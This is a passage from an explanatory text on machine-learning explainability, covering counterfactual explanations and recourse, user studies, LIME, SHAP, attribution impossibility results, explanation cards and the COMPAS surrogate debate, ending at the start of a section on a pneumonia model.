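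Images pose a different problem. When much the same search is applied to a network that labels pictures, it finds changes that alter the label but are too slight for people to see. Researchers had studied these changes as attacks, called adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the altered data must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until someone could specify what a realistic image is.

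### From an explanation to useful advice

A counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues show how this can mislead someone who treats it as advice. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells a refused applicant only that a higher income would have been enough. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant had stayed and waited for a raise, both features would have improved, and a smaller increase in income would have been enough. The applicant had no warning about changing jobs because the explanation mentioned only income.

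Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, respond by searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest altered data. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise would also increase the balance. The effect of a $10,000 raise can be worked out in three steps:

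1. Find what the general pattern leaves unexplained about this applicant. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance has some other source.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on salary. The balance becomes 30 percent of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

Now $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort as the size of a change relative to the feature's range, and by that measure the raise takes about half the effort of saving $5,000. An applicant who finds it easier to save than to get a raise would disagree, so the problem of comparing features remains.

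They also tried the approach on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model considered risky, the nearest counterfactual required him to be 38. Their program recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 people with bad results, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 percent more effort than following the program's recommendation under one type of model, and 65 percent more under another.

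Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others. They also prove that their method never recommends an action that demands more effort than the one the nearest counterfactual implies. Both proofs assume a correct and complete account of what causes what, with no hidden common causes. For the German data, they estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same records, and nobody knows whether those equations are right. Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that links between features could make a counterfactual a poor guide to future behavior. But they thought it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of, for example, age, pregnancies and body mass index, and harder still to convey it to the public. They added that someone who only wants to check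 their file for mistakes does not need a causal model, since a clerical error in one entry does not alter the others.

Even a correct causal model of a person's finances leaves out the rest of their life. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is thinking of changing jobs for better health insurance. Advice to build up more time in their current job may help them get the loan but still be bad advice for them overall.

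Advice can also go out of date while someone is following it. If the applicant with the missed payment takes a year to reach £42,000, and the lender has meanwhile raised its cut-off from 1.5 to 1.6, the applicant now needs £44,000. Lenders retrain their models routinely, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behavior in response to earlier explanations. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) tested methods designed to give durable advice, including causal methods, on simulated conditions that drifted over time. The advice failed more often when the drift was stronger.

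Wachter and colleagues suggested that an organization could keep a frozen copy of the old model for each applicant, or promise in a contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. Either would solve the applicant's problem by moving the risk to the lender, which would have to lend to some people its current model rejects. A lender bound by its explanations would probably set short deadlines or demand larger changes than its model requires, as a safety margin.

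### Several true answers and who chooses among them

Almost any decision has many true counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several families, based on necessary and on sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one family. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a varied set, so that someone who cannot raise their income might learn of another way to change the decision.

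Firms like counterfactuals partly because they keep most of the model secret, but several answers together can reveal it. The example lender has two short answers, an income of £42,000 with one missed payment or £30,000 with none. Anyone who knows that the lender uses a linear formula with these two features can work out the approval rule, which is an income of £30,000 plus £12,000 for each missed payment. More complex models take more answers to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to refuse any form of explanation that exposes their intellectual property.

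A lender that discloses only some counterfactuals also decides which ones. Barocas and colleagues give the example of interest rates. Each counterfactual describes how to reach a particular outcome, so a lender could tell an applicant what would have earned a high-interest loan and leave out what would have earned a low-interest one. The applicant might conclude that the high rate was the only one on offer. The lender might let the applicant choose the outcome, choose the one it thinks is best for them, or choose the most profitable one. Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the self-interested selection of explanations "explanation hacking".

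A well-intentioned lender faces what Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. To pick the most useful counterfactual for someone, it would have to know about their health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade their privacy. The researchers accept that some people might agree to this, as clients do when they confide in a lawyer. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, generally has no duty to act in the client's interest.

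Leaving out features that nobody can change can make counterfactuals more useful, but it can also hide the influence of race. Karimi and colleagues, for instance, bar their program from recommending a change of race or of anything that would imply one. In the law school example, that rule would have removed the only evidence of how the network treated the two Black students. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation built around easy changes can lead people to believe they controlled the outcome when it depended largely on something like race.

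### Counterfactuals as grounds for contesting a decision

Huang and Grote treat recourse and contestation as separate purposes that need different counterfactuals. People seeking recourse assume the decision was sound and need counterfactuals that show features they can change. People contesting a decision need counterfactuals that show features the organization should not have used. These are often features people cannot change, and the organization may prefer that they never find out about them. Huang and Grote then ask whether counterfactuals would give a layperson enough evidence to trigger a review of three kinds of faulty decision.

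Counterfactuals work best in cases of discrimination. A statement such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own, and Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on it even if it doesn't describe the smallest change that would have altered the decision. More often, a counterfactual is only a start. Employers that used personality tests rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Behm would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and also to show that his illness had lowered his result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

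The number of counterfactual statements to check grows quickly with the number of characteristics, because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. A model might reject a Black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have been accepted as a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. Two characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value.

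In Huang and Grote's second case, the model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. They imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him good grounds to object if he knows these facts about nutrition and his illness, and if he receives this counterfactual rather than one about, say, sleep.

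The third case is a mistake in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because an out-of-date record shows too much debt for her income. A counterfactual about this ratio would alert her, but the bank may send one about something else, and which one it sends can depend on an arbitrary setting. In the lender example, if the missed payment on the applicant's file is a clerical error, the applicant finds out when the income scale is £10,000 but hears only about income when it is £15,000. Huang and Grote think it would be better to show people their records and ask them to confirm the contents. Wachter and colleagues had argued for counterfactuals here because someone might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of entries. Showing people their records works for a one-page loan application, which an applicant can check in full, but counterfactuals are better for a profile compiled from years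 of purchases.

Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are poor tools for contesting a decision when the organization chooses them. They propose letting people query the model themselves, a limited number of times. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about race, instead of learning that he would have got the job with a PhD. The number is limited because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. To help people choose their questions, Huang and Grote also propose case workers who have legal, statistical and subject knowledge, and published summaries of the features that most affect the model's output.

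The proposal takes the choice away from the organization, but it also removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which were cheap and needed no experts. Huang and Grote admit this and leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also worry that people who are already advantaged would be best able to use such knowledge to game the system.

### Experiments with users

Several hundred algorithms now generate counterfactuals, according to *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), a review by a psychologist of reasoning. Few of their inventors checked whether people understand the results. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a survey of almost 120 papers, fewer than 20 percent of which included any test with users.

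In one experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an app. For about half of the participants, the app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read counterfactuals, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read the same content as a causal explanation, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. The counterfactual group had rated its explanations as more helpful than the causal group had, but its predictions were no more accurate. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

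Byrne's review finds the same pattern in other studies. People predict an AI system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but causal explanations help just as much. People still tend to rate counterfactuals as more helpful, so they may feel they understand a system better than they do.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, or counterfactuals with ranges of values. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. There were no significant differences between the types of explanation, so the study shows only that ranges are better than no explanation, although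 Röber and colleagues describe them as superior to the other types. When participants later had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, no group did better than any other. This is at odds with Byrne's review, perhaps because a price is harder to guess than a yes or a no.

Two studies are less encouraging about ordinary counterfactuals. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan decisions, people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw it without any explanation. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) counted correct decisions out of four, before and after participants saw an explanation. With counterfactuals, the average rose from 1.70 to 1.85 in one group and from 2.39 to 2.84 in another that perceived the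 AI as less accurate. Both gains were smaller than the 0.69 gap between the groups before they saw any explanation.

Counterfactuals may be better at persuading people than at informing them. Byrne describes experiments using a well-known problem about responding to a disease outbreak, on which most people have a firm preference. When an AI system recommended the opposite choice without giving a reason, a fifth to a quarter of participants switched. When it added that the outcomes of past cases would have been worse under the participant's choice, a third to nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation did not have this effect. In all these experiments people judged cases that were not their own, so the results do not show whether a refused applicant could use a counterfactual to get a loan or overturn a decision.

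### What counterfactuals do about each kind of opacity

Counterfactuals reduce secrecy only slightly, and the organization controls how much. The applicant learns one or two facts that mattered, while the rest of the model stays hidden. Wachter and colleagues propose that organizations provide counterfactuals on request, which does not help people who don't know that a system has scored them.

People need almost no expertise to read the explanation, since a sentence about £12,000 of income takes no training to understand, but they do need expertise to use it as evidence, as Yaojun would have to.

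A counterfactual can explain a decision without making the model easier to understand. A program can find a true counterfactual for a network that no expert can follow, but it holds only for one person and one set of changed values. If the model is not monotonic, an applicant who is told that £42,000 would be enough may fail at £50,000. A regulator also cannot judge a model from a collection of counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias, and that other forms of explanation are necessary where it matters how the system works.

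Counterfactual explanations do not address nonintuitiveness. The imaginary lender that distrusts suede could truthfully tell a refused applicant that laced leather shoes would have secured the loan. The applicant could buy a pair, reapply and get the loan, which would give them full recourse. But neither the lender nor the applicant would know why suede had counted against the applicant, or whether it should have.

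## A simple model that imitates a complex one: the wolf and husky classifier

A counterfactual gives one change that would have altered one decision. A developer checking a model usually wants to know more broadly which features it relies on. One way to find out is to use a surrogate explanation, a simpler model fitted to the complex model's outputs. The best-known method for building a surrogate around a single case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and its tests included a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any kind of model, because it only has to run the model and doesn't need access to its internals.

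### How LIME fits a line around one case

One of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues examined sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its output for one message, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It describes the message in terms a person can follow, as a list of the words present. For a photo it uses patches of similar neighboring pixels, even if the model itself works with the color values of every pixel.
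2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches grayed out.
3. It runs the complex model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from only a few of the words, and that matches the heavily weighted copies best.

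The formula's weights are the explanation. A word with a large positive weight pushed the model toward the class in question, and a negative weight means it pushed the other way. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

- f is the complex model.
- π (pi) is the weight for closeness. For an altered copy z of the original case x it is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ (sigma) sets the width of the neighborhood. A copy identical to the original counts fully, one at distance σ counts 37 percent, and one at twice that distance about 2 percent.
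- L measures how badly g imitates f near the case. It is the sum, over all copies, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².
- Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than a chosen number of words, and zero otherwise.

Trying every possible set of words would take too long, so the program first picks the words using a regression technique that drops weak predictors, then calculates their weights. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to do this for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

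The newsgroup classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of the messages its developers had held back for testing. LIME's explanations showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, the classifier was right only 57.3 percent of the time. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 percent). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. Most of the online workers who saw explanations from both versions side by side picked the better one, although they were not experts in machine learning.

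### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photos with LIME's explanations, which kept the most influential patches visible and grayed out the rest, and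 repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment's design favored it. No comparison group looked at the photos a second time without the explanations, and being asked the same questions again hints that there is something to find. Twelve students had already suspected the snow without help. The cue was also easy to see and name, and it was responsible for both mistakes among the ten photos. The experiment shows that a surrogate can confirm or prompt a suspicion of this kind, but not how people would do with a flaw that is hard to see or absent from all their test cases.

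### The neighborhood decides the explanation

LIME fits a straight line to something that may not be straight, so its answer depends on how far from the case it looks. Suppose a lender's model returns 1 (approve) for people with two to four credit cards and 0 for everyone else, and an applicant has four. A line fitted to samples close by has a different slope from one fitted to samples further away:

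| Numbers of cards sampled | Model's outputs | Slope of the fitted line | What the slope suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5 | Every extra card counts against the applicant |
| 1, 4, 7 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | The number of cards makes no difference |

Both lines correctly fit the same model for the same applicant. Changing the setting σ also changes the line, even when the samples stay the same. With all five samples, the slope is −0.50 when σ is one card and −0.11 when it is three. Someone who receives only the explanation can't tell which setting produced it.

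Each line is also misleading. The first correctly implies that a fifth card would hurt, but it also implies that having fewer cards would help. For a person with one card, it returns 2.17, while the model returns 0. The second line hides that this model uses only the number of cards.

A surrogate's "fidelity" is how closely its outputs match those of the model it imitates. In this example the first line accounts for 75 percent of the variation in the sampled outputs and the second for none of it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users such an estimate. Users could see from it that the second line fits poorly, but not that the first line stops being true two cards away. Some patterns can't be explained this way at any setting. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone covers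 the whole photo.

The altered copies are also generated at random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Narrowing the neighborhood improves fidelity, but this helps only up to a point. The imaginary lender with 500 decision trees gives the same score to every applicant between two neighboring thresholds. If a program varies income by no more than a dollar, almost every applicant's score stays the same, and the line is flat. The applicant learns nothing from this line, even though it fits perfectly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the general point that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still contain no information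 about it beyond the prediction itself.

### Surrogates for a whole model

To build a global surrogate, which covers every case, developers usually collect many past cases, replace their real outcomes with the complex model's outputs, and train a decision tree or a short list of rules on those outputs. Computer scientists have done this since at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from neural networks. Selbst and Barocas call the result a "model of the model".

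A surrogate tree, trained to copy a complex model's answers, often predicts better than a tree trained directly on the data, even when it falls short of the complex model. Selbst and Barocas explain that the algorithms that grow trees are greedy, meaning that they choose one branch at a time and never go back. They therefore miss some relationships that a small tree could express. The complex model has already found those relationships, so the surrogate only has to copy its answers.

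If the phenomenon is complicated, a tree that follows the complex model closely may have too many branches for anyone to read, and a readable tree will get some cases wrong. Suppose the lender with 500 trees fits a surrogate with 8 leaves that makes the same decision as the full model for 90 percent of applicants, and another with 400 leaves that does so for 98 percent. The smaller surrogate is easy to read, but its decision differs from the lender's for one applicant in ten, while the larger one reduces that to one in fifty but is so long that nobody will read it.

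Average fidelity can also hide errors concentrated in one group. The 8-leaf tree disagrees with the model on 100 of 1,000 applicants. If 50 of those are among the 100 self-employed applicants, the tree matches the model for only half of that group, no better than a coin toss, although its overall fidelity is 90 percent.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists fidelity and accuracy as separate criteria, but notes that in practice people usually judge a simplified model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. That comparison can be badly misleading. Two models that each classify 90 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly may disagree on as many as 20 percent of them if they make mistakes on different cases.

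Ribeiro and colleagues used another method to help people understand the whole model. Their program picks a few cases whose LIME explanations together cover the most important features, and a person reads only those explanations. In the newsgroup tests, people who saw cases chosen this way recognized the better classifier more often than people who saw random ones. The reader still has to guess how the model treats the other cases.

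### How SHAP differs from a surrogate's weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies the Shapley value, already familiar from reason codes, to any model's prediction. A SHAP explanation starts from the model's average output and adds one number for each feature, so that the total is exactly the output for this case. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of choosing the numbers satisfies three conditions:

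- The numbers must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
- A feature that is missing from the case must get zero (missingness).
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its number must not fall (consistency).

LIME's settings are rules of thumb, and its explanations violate the first condition, the third, or both. In the credit card example, the line fitted to the nearby samples returns 0.67 for the applicant, while the model returned 1.

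A linear surrogate's weights and SHAP's values also measure different things, even for a simple model. The lender that scores applicants on income and missed payments gave 0.9 to the applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment. If applicants average £34,000 in income and 0.5 missed payments, the average score is 1.4. A linear surrogate would recover the formula's weights, 0.05 for each £1,000 of income and −0.6 for each missed payment. SHAP divides the gap of 0.5 between this applicant's score and the average, giving −0.2 to income and −0.3 to the missed payment.

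A surrogate's weight is therefore the rate at which the score changes with a feature, whereas a SHAP value is the feature's share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. An applicant who earned exactly £34,000 would get a SHAP value of zero for income, even though a raise would increase their score as much as the same raise would for anyone else.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's procedure will produce SHAP values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way. These weights ignore how close a copy is to the original in LIME's sense. With four features, a copy that keeps only one counts as much as a copy that keeps three, and twice as much as a copy that keeps two. SHAP therefore explains a single prediction using cases that may be nothing like the original.

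### Methods that disagree and rankings that flip

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy favored denial according to one explanation and approval according to another.

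The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several datasets. One neural network, trained on criminal defendants' records, used only seven features, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders. The methods tended to disagree more on more complex models and on data with more features. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photo mattered.

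Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A rate of change and a share of a difference can rank the same features differently, and both rankings can be right. But when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 percent of the responses people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

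Even a single method can give conflicting rankings if a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied what happens when two features carry much the same information. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Training involves random choices, so one run may produce a model that relies more on income and the next an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. Over 20 runs, SHAP can rank income first about half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

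A computer-checked proof shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete for both models. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, so it can't avoid the conflict by leaving them tied.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values, and report a tie where two features are interchangeable. This makes the ranking stable, but if a lender uses only one of the 25, the average it gives refused applicants would include 24 models that played no part in the decision. SHAP values for the one model used describe that model correctly, but the applicant does not learn that another run of the same training program might have produced a different principal reason.

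### What an attribution does not imply

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can use attributions to answer questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their main result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, the method treats each feature as if it stood alone.

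The credit card model shows how such methods can fail. Suppose that 20 percent of applicants have fewer than two cards, 30 percent have two or three, 20 percent have four, and 30 percent have more. The model that approves people with two to four cards approves half of all applicants, so its average output is 0.5. Because the model has only one feature, a complete method must give an applicant with four cards an attribution of 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. A second model, which approves everyone with four cards or more, also approves half of all applicants. The attribution is again +0.5, so nobody could tell from it which model had made the decision. Yet the first model would still approve this applicant with one card fewer but not with one more, and the second would do the reverse.

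Bilodeau and colleagues proved that pairs like this exist for any such question if the model is flexible enough to change its behavior near the case without changing its attributions, as most neural networks are. A user who relies on a complete and linear method then has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. This result covers the worst case and does not apply to simple models such as linear ones. But the researchers also found that the methods often failed in practice on eight standard datasets.

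People do draw the conclusions the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the applicant with four cards, that means running it with three cards and with five.

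### Looking for a flaw nobody has mentioned

The students in the wolf experiment could see snow in the photos. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to depend on something irrelevant, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the X-rays of one group of patients, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how strongly they would recommend a model that recognizes dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals.

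One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw one of three explanations: a heat map of the pixels that affected the output, a test of how much concepts named in advance affected it, or the training images that most influenced it. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
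|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations rated the flawed model one point lower than those who saw none, which put their ratings in the middle of the scale. They were less sure of the model but did not reject it. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept test rejected it. The training images lowered ratings of the sound model as much as those of the flawed one, so they did not help participants tell the two apart.

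In separate measurements on medical images and dog photos, the heat maps highlighted the hospital tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, and all their models worked with images, so the results may not carry over to credit or hiring data. They conclude that these explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible flaw but are poor at raising one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown flaws. Even when an explanation shows signs of a flaw, it is only useful if the person looking at it notices them.

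Everything so far assumes an honest developer. A developer can also build a model so that its surrogate explanations mislead.

### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) accept most of this criticism and propose attaching the missing information to each explanation. The organization that supplies an explanation would also have to state what the recipient may conclude from it and for what range of cases.

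The researchers imagine a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. This doesn't show that similar patients have similar values, that the predicted risk would be higher if this patient were older, or that risk rises with age in general, though the doctor might assume all three. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age across a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but the predicted risk falls when the researchers change only the patient's age. Age also affects the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the values for age doesn't show those effects.

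The card for this explanation plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two dotted lines. To draw them, the program changes only each patient's age and records the largest and smallest change in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge the effect of age, at least for patients like this one. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use it for that purpose, and the card does not provide a corrected explanation.

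Günther and colleagues also made cards for counterfactuals. One card, for an applicant in an old set of German credit data, shows that savings of 100 marks would secure the loan. It also shows that any larger amount would work, that housing and other credits make no difference, and that changing jobs might make a difference. This answers several objections to bare counterfactuals. The advice also holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and the card does not explain why having one would count against anyone.

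The cards make the organization responsible for these checks, since it has the model and can run them, instead of a patient or applicant who can't. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help suppliers of high-risk systems meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Experiments are needed to test whether recipients would read a card correctly.

### A surrogate fitted from outside: the COMPAS score

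LIME and SHAP require someone to run the model on altered cases. Outsiders who study a secret system often can't do that and have only a record of past inputs and outputs. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, was in this position when it investigated COMPAS in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, computed the score from 137 items on a questionnaire and did not publish the full formula.

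ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to them, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features included age, sex, criminal history and race. Race had a large weight, and ProPublica concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were otherwise alike. The regression was in effect a global surrogate for COMPAS, fitted with only a few of the inputs.

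In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) repeated the regression on slightly modified data. They got the same large weight for race but thought it did not support the conclusion. ProPublica's formula assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount, as Northpointe's documentation implied. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. These scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but they fell on a curve. The researchers estimated that ten years of age lower the underlying score by about 0.56 points between 20 and 30, but by 0.21 points after 50.

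Modeling the effect of age incorrectly can produce a false result about race. A straight line fitted to the curve of COMPAS scores against age puts the youngest defendants' scores too low. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than white ones, so more of them had scores above the line, and a regression with no other way to account for the excess will attribute some of it to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the remainder with more flexible models. The best model had a typical error of 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

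Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction also has gaps. They had no answers to the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, so the score may depend heavily on the missing items. One of these is about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A score built on such answers could put Black defendants at a disadvantage without using race directly, and neither surrogate could show whether it does. For every accurate imitation of COMPAS that used race, Rudin and colleagues found another, almost as accurate, that did not, so fidelity alone was not enough to choose between them.

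The regression was only part of ProPublica's case. ProPublica also compared how often the score was wrong about Black and white defendants, which needs no surrogate. Northpointe rejected that analysis too, using a different definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", citing three replies, including that of Rudin and colleagues.

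Secrecy harmed defendants more directly. A New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula. A surrogate fitted to other people's records would not have helped him much, since it could only have estimated the true formula's output. Rudin and colleagues think that courts should use simple published models instead.

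### What surrogates do about each kind of opacity

A surrogate reduces secrecy if the organization publishes it or lets outsiders run the original model often enough to build their own surrogate. If outsiders have only past records, their surrogate is a guess about how the secret system works, and two careful groups can guess differently, as happened with COMPAS.

Explanations lower the expertise barrier but do not remove it. Anyone can look at a photo with the snow left visible. Yet Ribeiro and colleagues chose students of machine learning for that experiment because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations, and a layperson can easily misread a SHAP value of zero. People who experiment with a model may also form a poor surrogate of it in their heads. The website Credit Karma, for example, lets users see how a new loan or card would change their credit score. Selbst and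 Barocas fear that when the model is complex, users of such tools will settle on the simplest rule that fits the few results they have seen, and assume that only a handful of features matter and that each has a constant, independent effect.

Surrogates were designed to address inscrutability, but they raise the question of how closely they match the original model. A local surrogate is readable because it covers very little of the model's behavior, while a global one is either short and partly wrong or accurate and too long. Selbst and Barocas add that lists of important features work worst for the models where developers most want them, which gain accuracy from hundreds of features. If each feature contributes a little to a refusal, any short list is arbitrary, as with Taylor's imaginary scorecard.

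Surrogates do not reduce nonintuitiveness, though the wolf experiment can suggest otherwise. The students judged the classifier correctly because they already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. A surrogate for the suede lender's model could reproduce all three of its rules exactly, and nobody would know whether suede is irrelevant, like the snow, or a sign of credit risk, like a missed payment. Even in the wolf experiment, the highlighted patches showed that the classifier used the background, but not that it did so because of the choice of the 20 training photos.

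## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their wolf classifier to be wrong. In the 1990s, medical researchers found a similar fault in models they hoped to use on real patients. Their project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to lower health care costs by helping doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized and which could safely recover at home.

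### The rule about asthma

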